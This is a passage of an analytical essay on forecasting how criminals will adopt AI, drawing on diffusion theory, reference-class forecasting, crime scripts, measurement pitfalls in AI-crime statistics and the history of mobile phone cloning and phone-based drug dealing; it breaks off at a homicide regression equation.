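# Forecasting criminal uptake of AI from how offenders adopted earlier technologies

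## What the forecast is about and the ideas it uses

Forecasting the criminal uptake of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how many offenders will use AI systems to commit crimes, how soon, and for which crimes. Uptake ranges from an offender's first trial of a technology to routine use. One way to estimate it is to study how offenders took up earlier technologies, such as the telephone, the internet, automated hacking tools and cryptocurrency, and then assess how closely the uptake of AI is likely to follow the same pattern. The method draws on the psychology of prediction, the sociology of innovation, and the part of criminology that studies how people commit crimes rather than why they become offenders.

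Forecasts usually start from a demonstration that an AI system can, for example, write a convincing scam email or find a flaw in a bank's software. The consequences depend on three things that are easily confused: capability (what the tool can do for someone willing to use it), uptake (how many offenders use it, and for what) and harm (how much crime increases or becomes more serious as a result).

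A hand tool illustrates the difference between capability, uptake and harm. *Future Imperfect*, Ekblom's 2001 article on preparing for new crimes, describes the Gator Grip, a universal socket spanner that mail-order catalogues had begun to advertise. Public buildings had protected their fittings with oddly shaped bolts that ordinary spanners could not grip, but the new spanner could. That is a fact about capability, which anyone could check with the spanner and a bolt. Uptake is how many thieves bought one, and harm is how many more fittings were stolen. Ekblom calls the tool a boon for thieves and the old defence defunct, but gives no figures for purchases or thefts, and these cannot be worked out from the spanner's capability. Most thieves may never have seen the catalogues, and those who did may already have owned a hacksaw that could remove the fittings.

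### Predicting from a class of past cases

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) thought forecasters were too quick to feel that statistics are a poor guide to a new technology because nobody has seen it before. They separated singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is the record of outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. For example, a builder who thinks through a plan step by step sees that a strike, a late delivery and freak weather are each unlikely, but misses that at least one of them may well happen.

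Their remedy was what they called the external approach and later writers call the outside view: ask how long such projects usually take, and start from there. The set of similar cases is the reference class. How often, or how fast, the outcome occurred across that class is the base rate. Singular information still counts, but only as far as it has earned trust. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such intuitions have matched outcomes in the past (a correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect), and then computes:

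estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor thinks they can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough ρ of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. The same correction can be applied to crime, here with invented figures. Suppose a forecaster feels sure that fraudsters will be using some AI tool routinely within one year, but comparable tools took six years to reach routine use, and the forecaster's hunches have a ρ of 0.3. The corrected estimate is four and a half years.

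All this assumes that a reference class exists. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, and a critic could say the same of criminal AI. For such problems, Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting a quantity that is easier to compare across cases. For example, it is hard to compare the costs of development projects in different industries, but easier to compare the percentages by which they went over budget. The equivalent here is to forecast the uptake lag, which is the number of years between a technology becoming available and its routine use in a given crime, rather than the amount of AI fraud in 2030. Even technologies as different as telephones and cryptocurrencies have uptake lags that can be compared.

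A harder objection is that a method that pulls every estimate towards the average will almost never predict a revolution, and some people expect AI to be one. Kahneman and Tversky conceded this, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to name the exceptional cases will also name many ordinary ones by mistake. Their reply works when errors in both directions do about equal harm. When one missed exception could be disastrous, the forecaster needs the spread of past outcomes as well as their average, and people estimate spreads badly. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the truth typically fell outside people's 98 per cent ranges more than a quarter of the time. They advised taking the width of the range from the reference class too. Even a ρ of 0.4 justifies a range only 8 per cent narrower than the one for the whole class.

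The two psychologists admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Planners have since used the idea for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail, taking the reference class from a database of major projects (Collins, *The outside view*). A crime forecaster has only a handful of cases, and estimating a rough average takes far fewer cases than reliably estimating the spread.

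### How a technology spreads

A base rate measures how often something happens but doesn't explain why. The standard explanation of how people adopt new technologies is diffusion theory, which Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s from older work on imitation. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) set out the theory's parts and apply it to discussions on cybercrime forums.

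Rogers divided an individual's decision to adopt an innovation into five stages. A person learns that the innovation exists and how it works (knowledge), forms an attitude to it, often by talking with peers (persuasion), accepts or rejects it after trying it (decision), puts it to use (implementation), and then either keeps using it, perhaps adapting it to their needs, or gives it up (confirmation). Some people drop out at each stage, so the number of offenders who have heard of a tool or tried it once will exceed the number who come to rely on it.

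How fast people move through the stages depends on how they perceive five attributes of the innovation:

- relative advantage, its benefit over what they use already
- compatibility, its fit with their needs and values
- complexity, the difficulty of understanding and using it
- trialability, the chance to experiment with it before committing
- observability, how easily others can see the results

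Complexity slows uptake, while the other attributes speed it up. The Gator Grip rates well on nearly all of them because it is cheap, simple and compatible with thieves' existing habits. But offenders can rate a product quite differently from its lawful buyers. A blackmailer, for example, has more reason than a bookkeeper to avoid software that logs every request. Observability has mixed effects, because a method that visibly works attracts police as well as imitators.

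Across a population, individual decisions to adopt add up to the diffusion curve, which tracks the share of people who have adopted over time. The share grows slowly at first, rises steeply as people copy one another, and levels off when few are left to adopt, so the curve is S-shaped. It has a formula that can be fitted to data once they are available. Rogers grouped adopters by when they adopted: the first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority, and the last 16 per cent laggards. These shares are a convention based on dividing a bell curve at its mean and at whole standard deviations from it, and Dupont and colleagues treat them as indicative only.

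Rogers's percentages also add up to 100, which leaves out people who never adopt. That omission matters little for refrigerators, but it may greatly change a forecast about offenders, because half of a tool's eventual users could still be a small fraction of all offenders. The level at which uptake stops rising is called the ceiling, and it can't be estimated from Rogers's percentages.

Criminologists have made little use of any of this. Their field developed around the question of how people become delinquent and how they stop, and its theories of learning mostly divide behaviour into deviant and conforming. This works tolerably for street crime, where methods change slowly. Dupont and colleagues also suspect a prejudice among criminologists, who may falsely assume that criminals lack the openness and capacity for abstraction that new technology requires. They list few exceptions. Koller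 (2010) used diffusion theory to trace how subprime lending fraud spread through the financial industry, and Panas and Ninni (2011) modelled illegal music downloading among university students, where personal communication had influenced 80 per cent of adopters.

Dupont and colleagues also think the theory must be changed to fit offenders. Rogers and his followers studied farmers and patients whom somebody was trying to help adopt innovations. Offenders have people working to stop them, conceal what they know, and weigh efficiency against the risk of arrest. Dupont and colleagues propose adding a set of "change retardants" to the theory: rumours that a tool is a police trap, contradictory advice, well-publicised failures, and security habits that rule out untested software. When there are enough of these, adoption stops and starts instead of moving steadily through the five stages, and the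 S-curve flattens or stalls.

### Harvests, arms races and crime waves

The criminologists who did write about technology started with the crime. *Criminology and the crystal ball*, a short article by Grundy, Rogerson and Pease from the winter of 1998/99, reduces the relation between innovation and crime to three phases. First, designers bring out something new without thinking about crime. Offenders then find the weakness and exploit it, in a period that Pease named the crime harvest. Finally, somebody retrofits a solution. The article's example is the uPVC window, which early makers fitted with beading on the outside. Burglars found that this made entry easy, and manufacturers redesigned the window. Phone cloning is a better-known example of a crime harvest.

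Grundy and colleagues go too far when they say that the three phases "invariably" occur and can be found in every innovation from coinage to mobile phones. They base this rule on innovations they recall offenders exploiting, and nobody keeps a list of the ones offenders ignored. The scheme is still useful for describing what happens when offenders do exploit an innovation, and it includes the date when the fix arrives, which Rogers's theory leaves out.

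In the 2001 article, Ekblom describes offenders and preventers as locked in an arms race, in which knowledge of what works against crime is a "wasting asset" that needs constant renewal. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, gives the safe as the classic case. Offenders have used thermic lances and diamond-tipped drills, while preventers have used manganese steel, copper layers that carry the heat away, and internet-connected alarms. In this view, any apparent balance between the two sides is temporary. Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, interpret even the fall in crime across the Western world in the 1990s as a passing advantage for preventers that owed much to better car security.

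Payment card fraud fits the pattern. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that losses dropped markedly after shops had to seek authorisation for smaller purchases and card issuers found safer ways to post new cards. Losses later rose again through counterfeiting and online purchases, where nobody inspects the card.

A fuller theory comes from McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, who sorts crimes by how well the authorities understand the technology in them. A new crime involves a radical use of technology that police do not recognise and the law may not cover. As others copy it and investigators learn, it becomes an adaptive crime, a recognisable variation on an old offence, and finally an ordinary crime with statutes, case law and a line in the statistics. The swell of poorly understood incidents along the way is a technology crime wave, and McQuade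 offers an expression for its size:

magnitude = (complexity × intensity × diffusion) ÷ (recognition × understanding)

Intensity covers the harm done and the public outrage, diffusion covers how often and how widely incidents occur, and the two terms underneath stand for how well the authorities recognise and understand what is going on. McQuade supplies no measured values, and the terms share no scale, so the expression works only as a checklist. McQuade suggests using media coverage to measure outrage. This is odd, and it matters for AI, because a press scare would then enlarge the wave even if the number of offenders did not grow.

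These accounts differ about the shape of the line, and partly because the line counts different things.

| Account | What the line counts | Shape over time |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers's diffusion theory | People who have adopted | Slow rise, fast rise, level |
| Three phases (Grundy and colleagues) | Offences exploiting one weakness | Rise after a delay, then a fall when the fix arrives |
| Arms race (Ekblom) | Offenders' success against current defences | Repeated rises and falls, with no lasting level |
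| Technology crime wave (McQuade) | Incidents the authorities do not yet understand | A swell that subsides into ordinary crime |

Some of the conflict with the S-curve is only apparent. McQuade's wave falls because investigators come to understand the technique, which tends to stay in use, so a falling wave and a rising S-curve can describe the same years. A harvest on one badly designed window can likewise occur while better tools spread steadily among burglars. Rogers and Ekblom do disagree about the level part of the S. Rogers expects satisfied adopters to keep what they have adopted, while Ekblom expects any level to last only until somebody's next move. The card losses favour Ekblom, since anyone who projected their decline forward would have missed the effect of the internet.

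Policing can slow offenders' uptake of new technology or speed it up. Dupont and colleagues say that fear of arrest slows it. McQuade says that successful criminals dislike changing a method that works, and some never will, but that better enforcement against ordinary crime forces the smarter ones to find new tools. Both can be right, because offenders are pushed towards a new tool when police target the old method and kept away from it when police target the tool itself.

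### Crime scripts, bottlenecks and uplift

Offenders usually adopt a technology for a step in a particular crime, rather than for crime in general. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* gave criminologists a way to write down these steps. It borrowed from cognitive scientists, who had proposed that people know how to behave in a restaurant because they carry a script of entering, waiting for a table, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A crime script is the same kind of sequence for an offence, from preparation to collecting the money. For "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, Cornish lists five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If each scene has just two possible methods, there are 32 ways to commit the crime (2 to the power of 5), though offenders settle on a few that work. A new technology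 usually adds one more method to one scene.

Cornish recommended Rogers's work to criminologists in 1994 as a source on how such changes spread. Tremblay, Talon and Hurley (2001), in *Bodyswitching and related adaptations in the resale of stolen vehicles*, used scripts to explain a long rise in car theft for resale in a Canadian province between 1974 and 1992. They attribute the rise to many separate changes to the script, which an increasingly varied mix of participants adopted one after another. A single hump-shaped or S-shaped curve fits their case poorly. Several smaller curves, one for each change and each starting before the last has flattened, can add up to a rise lasting almost two decades.

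A script also shows where a new tool would make a difference. Suppose a crew of ringers can steal ten cars a week, disguise four and find buyers for six, so they sell four. A gadget that doubled the number they can steal would not increase sales, because disguise is the bottleneck, the step that limits how much crime they can commit however much the other steps improve. A tool that doubled the number they can disguise would raise sales to six, and finding buyers would then become the bottleneck.

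Uplift is the extra criminal success or scale that a technology gives compared with the tools offenders already have. Here the tool takes the crew from four cars to six, an uplift of 50 per cent, although it doubled capacity at the step it was built for. Uplift is measured against what the crew could have done without the tool, so if they could have reached six cars by hiring a second forger, the tool has saved them the forger's wages but added no stolen cars. They might well buy it to save those wages. Uptake would then be high with no increase in harm, and a forecaster who counted only users would wrongly report a growing crime problem.

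## Deciding what counts as uptake and how to measure it

The statement "criminals are using AI" can mean five different things. It can mean that offenders:

- discuss AI with one another
- have tried it
- use it routinely
- use it in a stated share of offences
- do more harm in total because of it

Discussion, trial and routine use are counts of people, and they roughly follow Rogers's stages of adoption. A share of offences is based on a count of crimes, and total harm is a sum of losses or injuries. These measures can give very different pictures of uptake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 investment fraudsters, of whom 600 have talked about AI on a forum, 200 have tried it and 50 use it every week. Those 50 commit 40 per cent of the frauds, but they used to commit just as many with scripts they bought from other criminals. Different newspapers could correctly report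 that 60 per cent of fraudsters are interested in AI, that 5 per cent rely on it, that it features in 40 per cent of frauds, and that victims are no worse off.

A forecast therefore has to specify one of the five meanings, along with a population, a type of crime and a date. "Will criminals be using AI on a large scale by 2028?" specifies only the date. If forums are busy in 2028 but losses are flat, people who gave opposite answers will both say they were right. A better question is what percentage of the money that people report losing to investment fraud in complaints to the FBI during 2028 will be in complaints that the FBI links to AI. The answer would measure a share of offences, weighted by money, among people who complain to one US agency.

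The revised question also has a starting value. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual report on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to count AI separately. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, AI-linked investment fraud came to $632 million out of $8.6 billion, or about 7 per cent.

That percentage is only a rough guide to actual use. The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, and many victims never realise AI was involved, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. If only a quarter of the losses to AI-assisted fraud carried the label, the true share would be about 29 per cent. The label could also overstate use, since some people may mention AI only because the fraudster offered them a supposed AI trading system. A forecaster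 can be fairly confident about the labelled share but very unsure about the true share, so the two need separate estimates.

### What each kind of record can show

Researchers have six main kinds of record to work with, and none of them covers all five meanings.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Delay | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | What offenders ask about, sell and complain about | Closed groups, offline crews, and whether anyone acted on the talk | Days | Sellers of criminal tools; firms that sell forum monitoring |
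| Interviews and court files | How a crime worked, and why offenders chose a tool | Offenders who were never caught or would not talk | Often years | Offenders who boast or play down their part; prosecutors who want a conviction |
| Police and victim reports | Victims, losses and types of crime | Unreported crimes, and tools the victim did not notice | Months to more than a year | Agencies that need funding; victims who want their money back |
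| Security filters | Attacks that arrive, including failed ones | Attacks the filter does not recognise, and how the attacker prepared them | Minutes for the firm, sometimes a year or more for the public | Firms that sell the filters |
| Blockchain records | Payments between cryptocurrency addresses | Cash and bank payments, and the tools behind the crime | Minutes for the payment, months or years to link it to an offender | Firms that sell tracing; cryptocurrency businesses |
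| AI developers' misuse reports | What offenders asked a model to do | Undetected users, other companies' models, and most of what happened next | Months | Developers, who want to look vigilant |

Most of the research uses forums, partly because they are easy to reach. *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024) links the growth of research on organised cybercrime in the 2010s to trading forums that anyone could read. But some criminal firms work offline, and a few have had office space. Even the largest forum collections miss this offline activity. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years, but limits its conclusions to the cybercrime underground and leaves out serious organised crime and states.

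Researchers also have to decide which posts count, because raw search results can overstate criminal interest in AI. Dupont and colleagues searched a security company's forum archive for talk about AI and its malicious uses, and found 12,707 threads from seven months of 2025. After checking each summary for relevance and applying their exclusion rules, they kept 163, or about one in 78.

Interviews and court files can cover the offline firms, but they take a long time to appear. Lusthaus describes how 150 leading Russian-speaking cybercriminals met in Odessa in 2001 to launch CarderPlanet, a market for stolen card data, citing a book published ten years later. A forecaster who needs to know about 2028 cannot wait that long. Interviews and court files are still the best sources on what offenders would have done without a tool, which forecasters need to know to estimate uplift.

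Blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments, provide data comparatively quickly, but a ransom payment looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the note. Analysts must also decide which addresses belong to criminals, which is one reason estimates of illegal cryptocurrency use conflict. Blockchains are most useful for measuring AI uptake when offenders pay a known seller of criminal AI services.

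Security filters record attacks regardless of what the attackers say about them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of malicious software (malware) with some link to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The team looked for these samples on customers' computers and found 12. The rest were mostly demonstrations, samples that security teams had submitted to test their own defences, and ordinary malware that used an AI product's name.

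This is a useful corrective to counts based on public malware collections, but twelve out of 405 is the share of known AI samples that reached a customer, not the share of all malware that involves AI. The researchers searched only for samples that somebody had already linked to AI, so they would have missed a program that a criminal had quietly written with a chatbot. Their data from customers' computers also end in June 2025, 14 months before publication, and AI changed a great deal in that time. The company also has a product to sell, and it reports that this product blocked every sample that reached a customer.

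AI developers have the closest view of actual use, because they can read what offenders ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Police statistics cannot break down use by step of the crime script in this way. But Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the percentages describe well-documented users of one company's model who got caught. Offenders who prefer a model that runs on their own computer would not appear in the data.

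### Three ways to misread the counts

Many alarming figures lack a denominator. People reported $893 million in AI-linked losses to the FBI for 2025, which is about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Percentage increases are even more misleading without a starting number, because a rise from one scam email to eleven is a rise of 1,000 per cent.

People also mistake talk about a tool for use of it. A forum thread may come from someone who is curious, is selling a useless product, or tried a tool once and gave up. Hughes and colleagues found substantial interest in AI but little disruption of the underground's established business. Talk can also understate use, since an offender with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Forecasters can still treat talk as an early sign if they know from past technologies how often it led to routine use and how long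 that took.

The hardest error to spot is counting better detection as growth. Anyone who counts detected users is really measuring a product:

number counted = number of users × share detected

If 1,000 offenders use a model each year and the developer's detection rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the number detected doubles from 100 to 200 even though offenders' behaviour has not changed. Guru and colleagues face a version of this problem in their study, where the share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half to 56 per cent in the second. They conclude that attackers using AI are growing in number and becoming more dangerous, though they grant that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

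The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because a share within a selected group of accounts can't show how many attackers there are. The second half has more support, since requests for help inside a victim's network became more common over the year while requests for help with building malware became less common. But this shift could also appear if investigators got better at finding intruders. Running the newest detection system on the previous year's records would show how much of the rise remains. The FBI's label will need similar care, because complaints that mention AI will increase as the public learns to recognise it.

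### The claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that AI was driving 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

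Siegel and colleagues listed eight ransomware groups that they said used AI and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups in 2024, whether or not AI was found in the individual attack. They divided this by 2,811, which they called the total number of recorded ransomware events, and got 80.83 per cent.

But 2,811 is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in another of the paper's tables, not the total for all ransomware. That table's heading describes all ten groups as associated with AI. If that heading is right, the share should be 100 per cent. It came out at 80 only because the list of eight omits two of the ten, Play and Medusa. Both the numerator and the denominator leave out every other ransomware group.

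The evidence that the eight groups used AI is also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a prediction about the year after the attacks they counted. FunkSec is the best-supported case because, according to Unit 42, several researchers believe a language model helped write its ransomware. Counting only FunkSec gives 74 attacks, less than 3 per cent of the same 2,811.

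The paper's figure for phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, has similar faults. Siegel and colleagues state that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000 per cent since 2022, but they give no starting number. The headline of the press release they cite is about an increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, which would include emails that people wrote themselves.

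The claim grew stronger as people repeated it, changing from a claim that certain groups had used AI for something into one about a share of offences. In the body of the paper, the 80 per cent are attacks by groups that use AI, while in the summary AI "drives" them. *Newsletter #59* (Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, 2025) described 80 per cent of attacks as "now powered by AI", and press articles such as TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) repeated this. By September, *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (Rosenquist, 2025) was presenting the number as evidence that criminals had taken up AI faster than anyone predicted.

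Security researchers then criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called its findings "almost complete nonsense" and said it offered no evidence that the groups were using AI. Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying an update was under way. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. With this reply, Siegel took a far more modest position and conceded that the measuring had yet to be done.

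The school also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its website. In May 2026 the article still carried an editor's note that the paper was being updated. Dupont and colleagues cite the episode as an example of exaggeration that helps the security industry sell through "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Within the industry, Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, says market demand for "AI impact" is feeding a cycle of hype, although Piazza also sees early signs of real adoption.

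The critics showed that the 80 per cent figure had no basis, but they did not offer a better one, and ransomware has changed since. According to the security company ZeroFox, another security company, Sysdig, described an attack in July 2026 in which an AI agent ran the ransomware. The agent's program generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the attackers almost certainly could not have unlocked the files even if the victim had paid. The case is good evidence that somebody has tried AI-run ransomware, but a gang that can't restore its victims' files will struggle to make money from it routinely.

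## What the telephone record shows

Offenders have stolen phone service and also used phones to commit other crimes. Phone companies track the money they lose to stolen calls, so there are yearly and even monthly figures for that theft. Drug sales arranged by phone cause no such losses, so the evidence for them comes from wiretaps, police testimony and a disputed statistical study.

### Mobile phone cloning

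US companies began selling mobile phone service in 1983, over analogue networks. Each phone identified itself by broadcasting its phone number and an electronic serial number, and the company billed the customer they belonged to. Anyone with the right scanner could intercept both numbers. *Clone Phones* (Bocchichio, 1997), the Drug Enforcement Administration's testimony to Congress, described thieves who waited with scanners at airports, bridges and tunnels. They then programmed the captured numbers into another phone, which took a skilled person about a minute. The company charged the calls to the victim's account until it or the customer noticed. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) also describes "tumbling", in which an altered phone sent out stolen numbers at random. Tumbling worked best outside the area where the numbers had been issued.

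Some offenders ran cellular fraud as a business. *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), a House Judiciary Committee hearing record, includes the case of a man in West Palm Beach, Florida, who sold calls to the Middle East around the clock. Accomplices scanned numbers in New York and sent him a new list every day by express mail. Secret Service agents seized about 26,000 account numbers when they arrested him.

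Cloning by itself probably cost $300 million to $400 million a year at its height, about half the figure usually quoted. Clarke and colleagues put the cost of cloning and tumbling at about $800 million a year by 1995. Estimates for 1996 run from $650 million, given by the Secret Service at the hearing, to $840 million, given by a phone company's fraud chief in Gregson (1998), *Fraud Shows First Decline*. But these totals seem to cover every kind of mobile phone fraud. Kyl, a US senator, blamed the 1995 losses primarily on cloned phones in *Cellular Telephone Protection Act*, a page for constituents, while people closer to the industry gave cloning a smaller share. An analyst quoted in *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*, in the trade publication RCR Wireless, thought it was about half of the total. Bocchichio put cloning losses at more than $1 million a day, and an industry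 official quoted in RCR Wireless' *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances* recalled as much as $300 million a year.

The first countermeasure to make a visible difference was a personal identification number (PIN). Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile asked its New York customers to enter one before each call, and reported fraud cases fell by 80 per cent between January and July 1995. Cases then began to rise again. The PIN was also sent over the air, and hackers learned to decipher it. Other cloners scanned numbers in one city and sold the phones in another, where the victim's own company could not see the calls as they happened. A forecast that extended the trend to July would have put the end of the problem several years too early.

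Later defences no longer relied on numbers that a scanner could copy. One, radio fingerprinting, compared a phone's signal with a stored record of the genuine phone's signal. The maker of one such system said it could cut off counterfeits in under seven seconds, according to RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight*. The other, authentication, used a secret key that the manufacturer programmed into each phone only once. The network checked that the phone held the right key before connecting a call. Authentication was slow to arrive because it needed new phones and upgraded networks. Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile started selling suitable phones in October 1995 and planned to turn the system on in New York the following spring.

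Losses then fell quickly. The industry's trade association told RCR Wireless (*Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?*) that they had dropped from more than $800 million in 1996, or 4 per cent of revenue, to around $150 million in 1998, only half of it from technical fraud such as cloning. The fraud chief in Gregson's article put the 1998 figure at $450 million, but also described a steep decline. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the industry's technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated cloning and tumbling by the end of the decade.

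It is less clear how much each measure contributed. In April 1998 Congress passed a law that let prosecutors convict people for knowingly possessing cloning equipment without proving intent to defraud, but this came too late to start the decline. The House Judiciary Committee already expected lower losses for 1997 in its February report on the bill, *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998), and largely credited the industry's technology. Arrests may have helped earlier, since they rose in Los Angeles from 500 in 1994 to about 1,800 in 1995. Digital phones, which were harder to clone, were also replacing analogue ones for commercial reasons, so some of the fall would probably have happened without any campaign against fraud.

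Clarke and colleagues found little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. People in the industry were less sure, and by 1999 they were worried about subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false or stolen name and never pays. Companies often recorded this as bad debt, so the official figures understated it. Falling call prices also reduced the recorded loss from the same number of stolen calls. Recorded subscription fraud in 1998 came to about $75 million, far less than cloning had cost at its height, so the recorded losses support Clarke and colleagues. But Gregson (2001), in *Fraud finds new face in identification theft*, reports that fraud was still shifting towards stolen identities three years later. Nobody seems to have followed individual cloners to find out what they did next.

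The whole episode fits Pease's three phases of innovation, harvest and fix, except that the first widely used fix failed.

### Stolen calls at a bus terminal

Bichler and Clarke, in *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*, describe a similar but much smaller case. From at least 1987, hustlers at the Manhattan terminal sold cheap international calls from its payphones. They used calling-card numbers they had overheard or watched people key in, and codes they bought from hackers. Some codes let them dial out through a private company's telephone exchange. The hustlers reportedly reserved one group of phones for calls to China and another for India. In April 1990 the terminal's 347 payphones took in $210,954, more than twice as much as the payphones at LaGuardia and JFK airports combined. Police struggled to collect enough evidence for arrests, and the people they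 did arrest were often back the next day.

The terminal's managers needed three attempts to stop it. By the end of 1990 they had blocked direct international dialling. The hustlers left but soon came back, because they had found that they could get around the block by dialling a long-distance company's access code first. Federal rules prohibited blocking those codes. The managers then removed 90 phones and put gates around another 110 outside rush hours. The gates worked, but they were ugly and somebody had to put them up and take them down every day.

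Finally, the managers hired a telecommunications expert, who used call records to work out how the hustlers were getting through. He wrote software that blocked international calls by every route and turned off the keypad once a caller had reached a company's exchange. In a trial on 24 phones, the number of calls longer than ten minutes fell from 713 in one 12-day period to 388 in a later one. All the terminal's phones had the software by June 1992, and the fraud disappeared.

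Payphone revenue did not rise at the Port Authority's other sites, so the hustlers probably did not move there. The evidence that they did not move to the surrounding streets and railway stations is weaker, because it is mostly a drop in newspaper coverage.

The costs fell on the terminal, whose annual profit from payphones dropped from about $2.56 million in 1990 to $750,000 in 1994, partly because it had lost the hustlers' business. The telephone companies could pass the cost of fraud on to their customers, and they were slow to help. The company that served the payphones objected that changing them would cost $350,000 and would only move the crime elsewhere. Mobile phone companies had much stronger reasons to act against cloning, because they did not charge customers for fraudulent calls and had to reimburse one another when a cloned phone was used on another company's network.

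### Phones in drug dealing

*Risk Actants and the Socio-Technical Evolution of Illicit Drug Markets Through Time* (Berry, 2026) reviews 53 documents and traces how drug dealers took up one communications device after another. In the early 1980s, retail dealers in the US and UK mostly worked from street corners, bars and crack houses, where both customers and police could find them. Pagers let dealers move around. A customer sent a phone number to the dealer's pager, and the dealer called back from a payphone to arrange the sale.

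Citywide pagers appeared in 1980, and by the end of the decade so many dealers carried them that paging companies were taking countermeasures. New Jersey banned pagers for anyone under 18, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. Officials also removed payphones or stopped them from receiving calls. Natarajan, Clarke and Johnson (1995), in *Telephones As Facilitators of Drug Dealing*, pointed out that many communities had focused on public phones and paid little attention to pagers and mobile phones, though large traffickers had by then moved on from public phones.

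The first commercial mobile phone cost $3,995, so the richest offenders adopted it first. Natarajan's *Understanding the Structure of a Drug Trafficking Organization* examines wiretaps of a New York cocaine business from early 1993. Investigators had tapped 34 phones, most of them mobile, in two months. Seven of the 12 phones that produced evidence for the prosecution belonged to the man who ran daily operations. Another member's job was to buy and constantly replace the group's phones and pagers.

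Cloned phones suited these traffickers because the calls were free and led investigators to somebody else. Bocchichio says the DEA began to find major Colombian organisations using them widely in the early 1990s. Investigators generally needed two to three weeks to obtain a wiretap order, and one New York manager changed phones every week or two. A cloner who worked with a Chicago group guaranteed the phones, replacing any that the phone company cut off too soon.

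Bocchichio's testimony also shows how use spread downwards. After 1995 the Colombian organisations switched to prepaid phones, calling cards and digital phones, partly because several big cases had shown that police could intercept cloned phones. In 1997 the gangs that distributed their drugs in US cities were still using clones widely. A forecaster who looked only at the top organisations would have seen a decline and missed this continued use. But the DEA was asking Congress for help, and its evidence came from cases where it was listening to phones. Such cases cannot show what share of traffickers used phones, cloned or otherwise.

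Prepaid mobile service arrived in 1994 and required no contract, identification or credit check. Handset and call prices were also falling, and Berry credits these changes with giving street dealers and their customers access to mobile phones. Police later learned to recover evidence from phones and to locate them through the network, and some dealers responded by going back to basic, disposable handsets. Berry regards online drug markets as a continuation of the same process.

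### Mobile phones and the fall in homicide

The best-known claim about this change is that it saved lives. In *It's the Phone, Stupid*, Edlund and Machado (2019) start from the fact that open street dealing depends on turf. A gang that controls a busy corner can keep competitors out and charge more, so the corner is worth fighting over. Once buyers and sellers can arrange by phone to meet anywhere, the corner loses its value. Edlund explains in *Do Cell Phones Reduce Violent Crime?* (Craig, 2019) that more dealers could then enter the market, which lowered profits and left less to fight about.

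Nobody recorded which dealers had phones, and for most of the 1990s there were no local figures for phone subscriptions at all. Edlund and Machado therefore used radio masts as a substitute. A federal register lists the location and construction year of every mast taller than 200 feet, from which they calculated the number per 1,000 square miles in each county. They compared this with homicide rates from 1970 to 2009 using the equation:

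homicide rate = β × mast density + county effect + year effect + error
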